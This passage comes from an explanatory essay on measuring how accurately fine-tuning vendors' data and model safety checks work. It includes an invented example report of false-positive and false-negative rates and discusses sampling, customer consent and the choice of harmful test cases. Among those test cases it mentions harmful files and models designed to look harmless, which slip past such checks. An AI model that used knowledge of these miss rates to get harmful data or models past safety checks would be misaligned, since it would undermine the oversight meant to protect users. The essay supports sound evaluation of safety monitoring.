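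An invented statement for both checks might read:

> In October and November 2026, we tested version 2 of our data check and version 3 of our model check. To measure false positives, we drew training files at random from customers who had agreed to take part, at most one per customer. Reviewers who did not know the checks' results examined the files until they had found 300 acceptable ones. The data check rejected none of these, so we are 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Sixty of the files contained violent, political or medical text; for these, we can say only that the rate is below 5%. Reviewers also judged 300 fine-tuned models from different customers to be acceptable. The model check blocked two of them (0.7%), and we are 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.1%. To measure false negatives, our safety team prepared 100 harmful files and 100 harmful models,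 including some designed to look harmless. The data check missed 10 files (95% interval: 6% to 17%), and the model check missed 8 models (4% to 15%). We will repeat these tests whenever we change either check.

The separate figure for violent, political and medical text would matter most to customers like Ayala and the academic with the political tweets. It is less precise because it is based on 60 files, but it would show whether the classifier rejected nearly everyone's files in one field.

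The rule of one file per customer is meant to keep the results reasonably independent, because three hundred files from one company's customer service department would mostly repeat the same test. Asking for consent weakens the sample, since customers with confidential or controversial data may refuse, but reading the files without consent could break vendors' privacy promises. Microsoft, for example, tells customers that it doesn't have access to their training data.

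A vendor could avoid the privacy problem by testing public datasets and naming them. These datasets would be less typical of customer uploads, but outsiders could submit the same files and compare the results. Only existing customers can submit files to OpenAI's checks, and only until OpenAI closes the service in January.

False negatives are harder to measure fairly. If 1% of jobs are harmful, a random sample of 300 would contain about three, so the vendor has to prepare most of the harmful cases itself, and its choice of cases largely determines the result. A team that wrote 100 files of open threats might report that the data check missed none, while the same check would have a far higher miss rate on the difficult cases in Egler and colleagues' study. The statement therefore has to describe, at least in general terms, how the team chose its harmful cases for the miss rate to be meaningful.
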